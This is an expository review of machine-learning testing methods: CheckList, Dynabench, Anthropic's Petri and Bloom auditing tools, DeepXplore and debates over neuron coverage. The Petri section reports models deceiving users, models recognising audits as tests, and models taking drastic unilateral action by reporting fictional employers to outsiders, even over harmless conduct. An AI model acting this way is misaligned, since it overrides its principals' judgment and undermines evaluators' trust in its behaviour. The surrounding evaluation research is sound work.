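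When the same people write both the training data and the test data, their habits can leave patterns in both, called annotator artefacts, that hide a failure. For example, if workers asked to contradict a given sentence often just add "not", a network can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", without comparing the two sentences. It will do well on held-out pairs from the same workers but badly on true statements that contain the word. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks for this kind of task and found that the networks' results on tests for such shortcuts depended on the random starting point.

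Adversarial data collection is meant to push writers out of their habits. On Dynabench, an online platform, people write inputs for a live model and try to make it fail. An input that the model handles correctly doesn't count as a success, so they have a reason to try something else. Ribeiro and Lundberg note that a round of collection on Dynabench can take months. They modelled the interface for their unaided writers on Dynabench, so the bilingual speaker wrote the sentences about mothers and doctors in a similar setting. People can see immediately whether an idea has worked, but they still have to think of the next one.

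### Automatic audits with Petri and Bloom

Newer tools have models conduct whole conversations instead of writing single sentences. *Petri* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an open-source program for finding unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deceiving users. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short brief describing a situation and what to look for. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the surroundings for the model being tested, and another model scores the conversation.

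For the first release, Anthropic's researchers ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models with each of five auditors, which produced 7,770 conversations. At a guess of ten minutes each, a person would need about 1,300 hours to read them all.

Petri also makes it much quicker to set up a test. Anthropic reports that one experiment took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the researchers already knew exactly what they wanted when they recreated the experiment. It also doesn't show whether Petri finds failures that people would miss, and Anthropic did not compare Petri with conversations that people had designed and conducted themselves.

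People still come up with most of the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations once a person has supplied one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions to the original 111. Most of the work was brainstorming, which drew on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Petri has since moved to Meridian Labs, whose current version, *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 seed instructions.

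*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one behaviour. The researcher defines the behaviour and can add example conversations. The tool then uses models to interpret the definition, invent scenarios, act them out and score the results.

Bloom lets the researcher set how varied the scenarios should be. With the diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten separate scenarios and four variations on each. To test this setting, Gupta and colleagues produced six sets with different values and had a model rate the diversity of each from 1 to 10. The ratings rose with the setting. The test covered only one behaviour, used a model as the only judge of variety, and included no scenarios written by people. It is still unknown whether 50 scenarios from Bloom are more varied than 50 from a group of experienced testers.

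The closest comparison with existing tests concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to favour an option linked to itself when it should be neutral. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier test by Anthropic's researchers, a match that had a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance. But Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom four example conversations that imitated the earlier test, so the result is better evidence that Bloom can extend a human design than that it can replace one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased when the amount of reasoning by the evaluating model changed, but the order of the other three models did not stay the same.

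Gupta and colleagues labelled only 40 conversations themselves, whereas the four sets of tests they published with Bloom involved 19,200. They compared their scores with those of several models, and Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. It may also be lower for behaviours unlike those they labelled, because they had refined the scoring instructions partly on this model's mistakes.

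### Habits of machine-written tests

Text written by models has recurring patterns too. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditors with real messages to chatbots. The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditors' messages, and "genuine" appeared 183 times as often. The auditors' messages also contained 5.8 times as many questions on average. The choice of model affected the content of Bloom's scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues requested scenarios to test political bias, GPT-5 generated mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 generated more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did.

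A model may behave better when it can recognise a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often Petri's coding audits could pass for real use. The average success rate was 4.6 per cent, and it rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor received instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products.

For the second version of Petri, Anthropic researchers compared human editing with an automatic filter. They rewrote the seed instructions by hand to make them more realistic, and separately added a model that rejected implausible messages from the auditor. They then counted how often the tested models stated that they were in a test. Among Claude models, the median reduction in such statements was 21.7 per cent with the rewritten instructions, 37.2 per cent with the filter and 47.3 per cent with both.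 The combined reduction is close to the figure of about 51 per cent expected if the two methods worked independently, so each seems to have fixed mostly problems that the other did not.

When the tests were made more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this was not necessarily an improvement. Researchers read the conversations and found that some models had failed to detect the temptation, which now appeared later, among ordinary material.

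### What people notice

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could tell models instructed to adopt odd habits from the same models without the instructions. It succeeded for nine of the ten habits, but not for self-promotion. People who read the conversations found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the researchers had been wrong to expect Bloom to find a difference.

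Reading transcripts can also suggest new tests. Some models in Petri's scenarios tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. Anthropic's researchers read conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and identified four factors that might encourage this, including the freedom to act alone and the involvement of senior managers. Controlled experiments on several models confirmed that three of the factors had a substantial effect. The fourth, dramatic hints in the documents, measurably affected only two models. The researchers also designed scenarios without wrongdoing, in which a company dumped clean water into the ocean, and models sometimes tried to report that too.

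People also know what a system is for. The Microsoft team proposed testing sentences such as "There was no AC", which is a complaint only because travellers expect air conditioning. They also thought of hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect criticism such as "I wish it was good". Ribeiro and colleagues had designed CheckList and written their own tests for the same service, but had not thought of these.

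Such knowledge varies from person to person. In the study of political comments, half of the 24 participants described themselves as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Six other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by members of their side about twice as often as those by people from the other side. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to recruit testers from the groups that a system's mistakes would affect.

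## Experiments with DeepXplore and neuron coverage

CheckList, AdaTest and Petri all depend on somebody's idea of what might go wrong. DeepXplore instead runs several networks on the same input and calculates which changes to that input would make one network disagree with the rest. Pei and colleagues tried it on 15 networks and found thousands of disagreements. Many researchers have since doubted that tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults.

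### How DeepXplore changes an input

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job and a seed input that they all put in the same class, such as a handwritten 5. The seed needs no label. DeepXplore picks one network at random and alters the image until that network classifies it differently while the others still classify it as a 5. It also tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated.

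A single formula combines the two aims, and the program looks for changes to the input *x* that raise its value:

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*, *c*) − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*, *c*) + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *c* is the class on which the networks agreed, and *F*ₖ(*x*, *c*) is the probability that network *k* gives to that class. Network *j* is the one picked at random, and the sum runs over all the others. The last term, *f*ₙ(*x*), is the output of an inactive neuron *n*. The tester sets λ₁ to control how hard the program pushes network *j* away from its answer, and λ₂ to control how much weight the output of neuron *n* gets.

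Suppose three networks give the class "5" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the program picks the third. With λ₁ at 1, the first two parts of the formula come to 0.98 + 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.99. If a darker image lowers the probabilities to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the result rises to 1.45, and the third network probably classifies the image as another digit. With λ₂ at 0.1, as in most of the experiments, a neuron whose output rises from 0 to 0.6 adds only 0.06 to the total.

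To find such changes, the program uses gradient ascent. For every number in the input, it calculates how fast the formula's value would rise if that number increased slightly. These rates form the gradient, *G*, and the program takes a step of size *s* in that direction:

*x* ← *x* + *sG*.

DeepXplore repeatedly adjusts the input until network *j*'s output differs from the others', then saves the input and moves to the next seed. Training uses a similar calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the input. DeepXplore stops when the saved inputs reach the neuron coverage the tester requested.

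Before each step, DeepXplore adjusts the gradient so that the new input stays realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering part of it with one small rectangle, or adding several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the program could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares features and permissions, so that the app would still work.

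Most of the image experiments used only the lighting change, which adds the same amount to every pixel. With 256 levels of grey, this change can shift a picture by at most 255 levels in either direction, so a simple program could try all 510 versions of a seed without calculating a gradient. The gradient is more useful for the Android apps, which have 545,333 yes-or-no features in the dataset.

### The coverage formula

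Pei and colleagues define neuron coverage in words as the share of neurons that the test inputs activate between them. But the formula printed in the paper contains the symbol ∀, "for all", which would count a neuron only if every test input activated it. The correct symbol is ∃, "there exists":

coverage = (number of neurons *n* for which some input *x* in the test set gives out(*n*, *x*) > *t*) / (total number of neurons),

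where out(*n*, *x*) is the neuron's output and *t* is the threshold for counting it as active.

The verbal definition of neuron coverage and the printed formula give very different results. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, for coverage of 62.5 per cent. Suppose a second picture activates four neurons, two of them new. Together the pictures cover seven of eight neurons by the verbal definition but only two of eight by the formula. Under the formula, adding a test could never raise coverage. The experiments evidently followed the verbal definition, since coverage of the smallest digit network rises from 32.7 per cent with ten images to 57.7 per cent with the full test set. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the formula with the same mistake.

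A coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold *t*, so it means little without it. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, one input covers four of a network's six neurons if *t* is 0 but only one if *t* is 0.75.

### Results on 15 networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks. For each network, they started from 2,000 inputs chosen at random from the test set.

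| Task | Neurons per network | Disagreements from 2,000 seeds | Highest coverage with ten random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 827 to 1,968 | 33.1% |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.5% |
| Steering a car from camera images | 844 to 1,560 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF documents | 402 to 802 | 789 to 1,253 | 19.8% |
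| Detecting malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 2,000 for each | 28.6% |

Of the 30,000 attempts, 24,470 (82 per cent) produced a disagreement. The program ran on a laptop and took about a second for each, on average. No team of people could write tests at that speed. The networks were not obviously poor. The digit networks, for instance, all had an accuracy above 98 per cent on held-out images.

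The last column of the table uses a threshold of 0.75. The same ten inputs ran every line of the networks' Python code, and Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage measures thoroughness much better than code coverage. The result shows that code coverage is useless here, because a network performs the same multiplications whatever the picture contains. But neuron coverage could rise more slowly than code coverage and still be unrelated to faults.

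DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4 per cent more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2 per cent more than adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes meant to fool a network. These gains are unsurprising, since DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods designed to raise coverage.

Pairs of digit images give better evidence that neurons reflect what an image contains. Two images of the same digit activated 74 neurons in common, out of about 84 that each activated, while images of different digits had only 46 in common. Low coverage may therefore be a sign that a tester's images are too alike. High coverage is less informative, since the full set of 10,000 PDF test files activated every neuron, yet DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements per network by altering 2,000 of those files.

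Full coverage can also take very few inputs. DeepXplore left out the fully connected layers, whose neurons were hard to activate, and reached 100 per cent on the digit networks from nine seeds, so at least one of the ten digits was not among them. For the ImageNet networks, 35 seeds were enough, although the photographs belong to 1,000 categories. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have left most of those categories untested.

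### What the disagreements prove

If networks disagree about a valid input that has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Pei and colleagues count every disagreement as an erroneous behaviour, but some of the altered images may be invalid inputs, and two slightly different steering angles may both be safe.

Because the seeds have no labels, all three networks may start with the same wrong answer, and the one that then departs from the others may be right. This can account for only a few of the disagreements. The best PDF network is wrong on about 3.5 per cent of its test files, so all three can be wrong on at most about 70 of 2,000 seeds.

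The Android results are the most convincing. Adding an unused permission to a malicious app leaves its code as harmful as before, so the expected output is still "malicious". DeepXplore changed one network's classification for every seed it tried. Nobody had to run the altered apps in a sandbox, which partly addresses Pei and colleagues' concern about the cost of labelling malware. The PDF results need more caution, because DeepXplore altered 135 numbers that describe a file, such as its size, and someone would still have to build a working file to match them.

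Retraining provides some further support. Pei and colleagues labelled 100 of the generated digits by a majority vote of the networks, added them to the training data, and trained for five more rounds. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than with the same number of random images or adversarial examples. Badly wrong labels would probably not have helped. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the disagreements and how much from the extra coverage.

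### Distance is not variety

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term in DeepXplore's formula most directly by comparing runs with λ₂ = 1 to runs with λ₂ = 0, which switches the term off. They measured the "diversity" of the generated digits by summing the differences in pixel values between each new image and its seed.

| Run | Diversity without and with the coverage term | Neuron coverage without and with it | Disagreements without and with it |
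|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 and 283.3 | 69.4% and 70.6% | 871 and 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 and 253.2 | 66.7% and 67.8% | 789 and 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 and 182.7 | 68.9% and 70.2% | 734 and 658 |

The coverage term increased diversity, measured by pixel distance, in all three runs, but it reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that many disagreements may have the same cause, so a smaller, more varied set could be better. That aim is sensible, but pixel distance does not measure whether disagreements have different causes. The experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a greater distance mostly meant that the program had lightened or darkened the images. For example, a hundred very dark 5s that a network misreads for the same reason would get a high score.

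*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short conference paper, offers a different explanation for why tests with high coverage succeed. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the space that coverage measures divide up, but natural examples were very sparse. It therefore suggests that earlier methods found faults because they searched for inputs that fool a network, and that coverage contributed little. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since it found more disagreements when it ignored coverage.

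### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

To test coverage on a larger scale, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activity among the neurons in each layer. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities they wanted in a test set.

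| Quality | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes many errors | 2 | 33 |
| Looks natural, by automatic measures | 1 | 44 |
| Leads to a wide spread of outputs | 3 | 21 |

The third quality matters because a network may assign nearly every image in a test set to the same wrong class. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program that alters images to raise coverage tends to push them towards those classes.

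The experiment is strong evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about coverage as a description of ordinary test sets. Requiring an attack to also spread activity among neurons could easily make it worse at causing errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they do not claim neuron coverage is useless, and that they found a lack of correlation, not a lack of causation.

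Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with a score that estimates how much an input must change before a network's answer changes, so networks with higher coverage seemed slightly easier to fool.

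That finding is less damaging than it sounds, because Dong and colleagues calculated coverage for every network with the same original test images and so compared networks rather than test sets. Their retraining experiment is closer to what a tester does. Adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage by different amounts, but larger increases were not associated with larger improvements in the retrained networks. The results also varied with network design, and one family of networks often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

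Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also studied retraining, using inputs from a coverage-driven generator called DeepHunter. According to the replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that higher coverage did not bring a corresponding rise in network quality. DeepHunter was also less effective than a standard attack that ignores coverage. Three groups using different methods thus failed to find the benefit that DeepXplore's coverage term was supposed to bring, though all three relied heavily on adversarial examples.

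### Measuring the variety of inputs directly

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images to study whether a varied test set finds more faults than a uniform one of the same size. They measured variety without looking inside the network under test.

Their method passes each image through VGG-16, an existing image classifier, and takes a list of numbers from one of its later layers as a description of the picture's shapes and colours. These lists become the rows of a matrix *V*. The "geometric diversity" of the set is

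*G* = det(*VV*ᵀ),

the square of the volume that the rows span. With two images and two features, the volume is an area. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the images have nothing in common and *G* is 1. If the second row is (0.9, 0.1), the images are nearly alike and *G* is 0.01. Two images with identical features give zero, so the method requires testers to remove duplicates first.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also counted faults more carefully than DeepXplore did. A network may misread 50 similar 9s for one reason, so they grouped misclassified images that had similar features and similar errors, and treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85 per cent of the images in a single group. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67 and 69 per cent of that group's remaining images, compared with 28 and 30 per cent of the images in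 other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect separate causes, though imperfectly.

They then drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the diversity and coverage of each set with the number of faults it revealed. For four pairings of network and dataset, the correlation between geometric diversity and faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, and almost all of these results were statistically significant. For neuron coverage, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Only two of the 20 results were significant, and one significant result would be expected by chance.

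The link between diversity and faults might come partly from the method itself, because both depend on image features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether test sets that covered more groups of images in general also contained more faults. They found no positive relationship, which makes this objection less serious.

The correlations are still weak. A value of 0.3 means that diversity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in how the test sets rank by number of faults. The study compared random sets, so it doesn't show how many more faults a tester would find by deliberately building a diverse one. A second measure of diversity, based on how well the set compresses, barely changed when the number of classes in a set rose from one to ten, and it took about an hour to calculate for 100 images.

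### The case for refined coverage measures

Defenders of coverage can reply that DeepXplore's measure is crude because it treats a neuron as either on or off and ignores how neurons work together. Later measures divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections, or record which neurons are the most active in each layer. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested one measure based on the most active neurons, using a network that classifies small colour photographs. Its correlation with faults was 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for test sets of 200, 300 and 400 images, as high as for geometric diversity, but close to zero for sets of 1,000 images.

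*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions, and reports that coverage of these parts helps assess how varied a test set's content is. But the evaluation used adversarial examples, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that several studies found a link between coverage and errors with such inputs but not with natural ones.

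The most ambitious refinement is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together, across the test set, and it needs no threshold. In their experiments, it outperformed the older measures. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these results and accept that thresholds distort a neuron's behaviour, but argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure.

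Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. For a single neuron, NLC uses the variance, which here is 100. If the tester adds two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues ignore inputs that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the ±10 inputs come first, the score stays at 100, but if the ±5 inputs come first, it rises to 25 and then to 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent.

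NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues further question the evidence that it outperforms other measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, and judged each measure by whether it ranked test sets in that order. This test favours measures of variety, which may not predict faults well.

These objections do not rule out using NLC to compare the variety of two test sets, as long as the tester does not treat it as a percentage of work completed. Pei and colleagues intended a larger role for coverage. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers published since DeepXplore and list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

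### Errors that all the networks share

Differential testing does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, since a program can look for disagreements between networks without measuring coverage. However, it misses errors that all the networks share. Suppose one network is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and the others all give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those. The networks then agree on a wrong answer for 3 per cent of inputs, so disagreement can reveal the network's errors on at most 2 per cent. In general, if *p* is the network's error rate and *r* is the share of its errors that all the others repeat, disagreement can reveal its errors on at most a fraction *p*(1 − *r*) of inputs.

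| Network's errors in 10,000 inputs | Share that all the others repeat | Errors that disagreement can reveal | Errors that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 0 |
| 500 | 30% | 350 | 150 |
| 500 | 60% | 200 | 300 |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 160 |

In the last row, the network makes fewer than half as many errors as in the row above, but its disagreements fall by four fifths. A tester who counted only disagreements would greatly overestimate the improvement.

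Pei and colleagues acknowledge the limit but consider it minor, because developers build and train most networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. This would be right if errors were independent. Two digit networks that were each wrong 5 per cent of the time would both be wrong on about 25 of 10,000 images, and if they chose among the nine wrong digits at random, they would make the same mistake on only about three. When two malware detectors are both wrong about a file, they always make the same mistake, because there are only two possible answers.

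Separately written programs do not fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written at two universities from the same specification, and ran a million tests on them. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is probably because some inputs are hard for everyone, so even programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places.

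Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it differs from the 60 per cent in the example above. If the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, it repeats only 30 per cent of the first model's errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. Differential testing may therefore become less useful as models improve.

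The networks in Pei and colleagues' experiments were less independent than their argument requires. The three networks for recognizing digits belong to one family and learned from the same 60,000 images, and the three steering networks are variants of one Nvidia design and share training data. If the training labels contain a systematic mistake, all three networks in a group are likely to learn it.

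Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find mislabelled training data, and their experiment illustrates a danger of comparing networks. They trained two copies of a digit network, one on correct data and one on data with 30 per cent of the 9s relabelled as 1s. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, Pei and colleagues found 95.6 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. The method worked because one network was trained on clean data. If both had been trained on the same faulty labels, they would often both have classified a 9 as a 1.

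A tester can catch some shared errors with a rule, like those in CheckList, about how two outputs should relate. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, a steering network correctly turns left in a road scene but turns right, towards a guardrail, when the image is slightly darker. A small change in brightness should not reverse the direction of the turn, so the tester can spot this error with one network, even if every other network also turns right. Such a rule doesn't help if the network is already wrong about the seed input. For those errors, the tester needs a correct label or another network whose training data did not contain the same mistakes.

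## Human checks of automatically generated tests

DeepXplore turns a seed image into an apparent failure in about a second, but a person may no longer recognise the altered image. Researchers have since shown people the output of several such generators. In the worst cases, people confirmed fewer than one in ten of the apparent failures.

### Three ways to make an input

Most generators start from something with a known expected output and assume that the new input they create has the same expected output. Riccio and Tonella sort generators into three families according to what they change.

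The simplest test generators change the pixels of existing images. DeepXplore brightens an image or covers part of it. DLFuzz, a similar program that needs only one network, adds faint noise chosen to make a wrong answer more likely. People can usually still recognize the image if the changes are small, but the generated images always stay close to the originals.

Other generators use a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images like those in some collection. It turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. The latent space is the set of all such vectors, and vectors close together usually give similar pictures. A generator can therefore alter a picture by altering its vector:

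*x*′ = *G*(*z* + *δ*),

where *z* is the seed's latent vector, *δ* is the change and *G* is the generative model. Sinvad, for example, adds a random amount to one number in *z*. Feature Perturbations, the method from *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, changes values in the model's first layers, which represent high-level features of the picture. A small change of either kind can alter the slant and shape of a whole digit, so the new image may be quite unlike any in the original collection. It may also turn a 5 into a 6, and the generator will still expect a 5.

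The third family edits a model of the scene. DeepJanus describes a handwritten digit as a set of curves, moves some of the points that control them, and redraws the digit. It too gives the new image the original's label. In a driving simulator, the scene model can sometimes supply the expected output directly, because the program sets the pedestrian's position. But someone has to build the model first, and Riccio and Tonella found no suitable one for the varied photographs in ImageNet.

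### Metamorphic relations

Keeping the seed's label is the simplest example of a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the correct output should change when the input changes in a known way. If *T* is the change to the input and *R* is the matching change to the output, a network *f* obeys the relation on an input *x* when

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *R*(*f*(*x*)).

If *T* makes a photograph slightly darker, *R* keeps the label the same. If *T* mirrors an image of an empty road, *R* reverses the steering angle, so 10 degrees left becomes 10 degrees right. Some relations only limit the new output, such as CheckList's rule that adding an insult to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

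The tester needs no label for *x*, but a network can satisfy a rule and still be wrong. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead satisfies the mirror rule on every road. When a network breaks the rule, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the rule alone.

Somebody who understands the task also has to decide where a rule holds. Turning a digit upside down changes a 6 into a 9, leaves an 8 as an 8, and makes a 4 unreadable. For steering angles, exact equality is too strict, so the tester must choose a tolerance *ε* and require

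|*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *R*(*f*(*x*))| ≤ *ε*.

If a tester sets the tolerance *ε* at 5 degrees, a network that steers 10 degrees left on one road and 7 degrees right on its mirror image passes, because the angles differ by only 3 degrees. If she sets *ε* at 1 degree, the network fails, although both angles may be safe.

The rule that a slightly darker image of a 5 still shows a 5 also fails once the image is too dark to read. Test generators apply such rules automatically, often without a reliable way to detect when a change has gone too far.

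### An automatic estimate of invalid tests

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, estimated how often automatically generated tests are invalid. They ran the test generators DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks. Four read MNIST digits, and four read digits from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. On average, 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid.

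Dola and colleagues checked these images with a variational autoencoder instead of human judges. This is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on the same images as the networks under test. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image does not belong with the training images. They set the cutoff at the score that best separated digits from unrelated pictures, such as photographs of clothing.

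The results depended heavily on the type of change. Covering part of an MNIST digit with a rectangle made more than 90 per cent of the images invalid for all four networks, while adding several tiny rectangles made less than 1 per cent invalid. The results depended just as heavily on the checking program, so the 42 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of the autoencoder. For one MNIST network, the autoencoder rejected less than 1 per cent of DLFuzz's images. PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, rejected all of them when Dola and colleagues used it instead.

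The study gives another reason to be careful with neuron coverage: invalid images can increase it. In one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons. Adding 100 invalid images raised the total to 42. A tester who used coverage as a target would have counted the invalid images as progress.

To produce more valid images, Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to the formula that DeepXplore maximises. The revised program produced 5.6 times as many valid digits as the original and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. But the autoencoder was used both to guide the search and to determine which images counted as valid, so the experiment cannot show that people would have accepted more of them.

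### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to check automatically generated test images. They used five generators to make 100 images each from MNIST and SVHN, and four of the five to make 20 images each for ImageNet. The intended label was always 5 for the digits and "pizza" for the photographs. The network under test had assigned some other label to every image, so the generators recorded all of them as failures.

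Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had two of them look at each image. For the digit images, participants chose one of the ten possible labels or said that the image did not show a digit. Riccio and Tonella discarded an image when its two participants disagreed about whether it was valid. The table gives the results for each set of 100 images. The numbers of labels kept are calculated from rounded percentages.

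| Generator | MNIST: judged valid | MNIST: valid and still a 5 | SVHN: judged valid | SVHN: valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 | 69 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 98 | 70 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 96 | 56 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 50 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 89 | 46 | 4 |

Sinvad's house-number images show how a generator can record a correct answer as a failure. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 of the 100 images, judging 67 valid and 7 invalid. They confirmed the seed's label, 5, for only 9 per cent of the valid images, or about 6. The other 61 were readable, but one, for example, looked like a 1. A network that answers "1" to such an image is right, but the generator records a failure.

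The 26 images the assessors disagreed on might include more real failures. Even if all of them were 5s, the total would be 32 out of 100.

Across all five generators, assessors confirmed about 114 failures in 500 house-number images (23 per cent) and about 362 in 500 MNIST images (72 per cent). House numbers are harder for people too, because the images are small and blurred. The assessors disagreed about whether roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images were valid, compared with at most 7 per cent of the MNIST images.

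A tester could also find errors by labelling ordinary images. The house-number network came from Dola and colleagues, who report that it reads 96 per cent of its test photographs correctly. A person who labelled 100 ordinary photographs would therefore expect to find about 4 errors, and checking 100 images from Sinvad confirmed 6. Sinvad's images might reveal errors of a different kind, but they saved almost no checking. DLFuzz was far more productive on MNIST, with 98 confirmed failures in 100, while the network is wrong on fewer than 2 in 100 ordinary digits.

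DLFuzz reliably preserves an image's label because it changes the image very little. Riccio and Tonella argue that this kind of noise rarely occurs outside an attack, except when a camera malfunctions, so the failures it causes matter more for security than for ordinary use. Generators that produce really new images are more useful for ordinary testing, but people have to check their output more carefully.

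DeepJanus describes images with curves, so it depends on how well curves suit the task. They suit MNIST digits, which are white strokes on a black background. The same method produced black-and-white outlines for house numbers, and these looked nothing like photographs. People could often still read a digit in them, but it was usually no longer a 5.

The ImageNet results come from only 20 images per generator. All 20 from Feature Perturbations were valid and still showed a pizza. The assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's images and judged 6 of those valid. Because all the tests used one digit and one food, the rates might differ for other classes. For example, a 5 may turn into a 6 or a 3 more easily than a 0 turns into a 4.

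### Automatic validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella tested whether two validators could take over this checking. Both measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds an image. Dola and colleagues had already used one of them, DAIV, and the other, SelfOracle, came from research on self-driving cars. On average across the generators and datasets, the validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

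That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people judged most of the images valid. A validator that accepted every image would have scored about 88 per cent by the same calculation.

On MNIST, both validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted all 19 of the images that people had agreed were invalid. Most of these came from DeepXplore, which had brightened some digits until the picture was almost completely white. DAIV rejected 138 images, all of which people had judged valid, and SelfOracle wrongly rejected 60.

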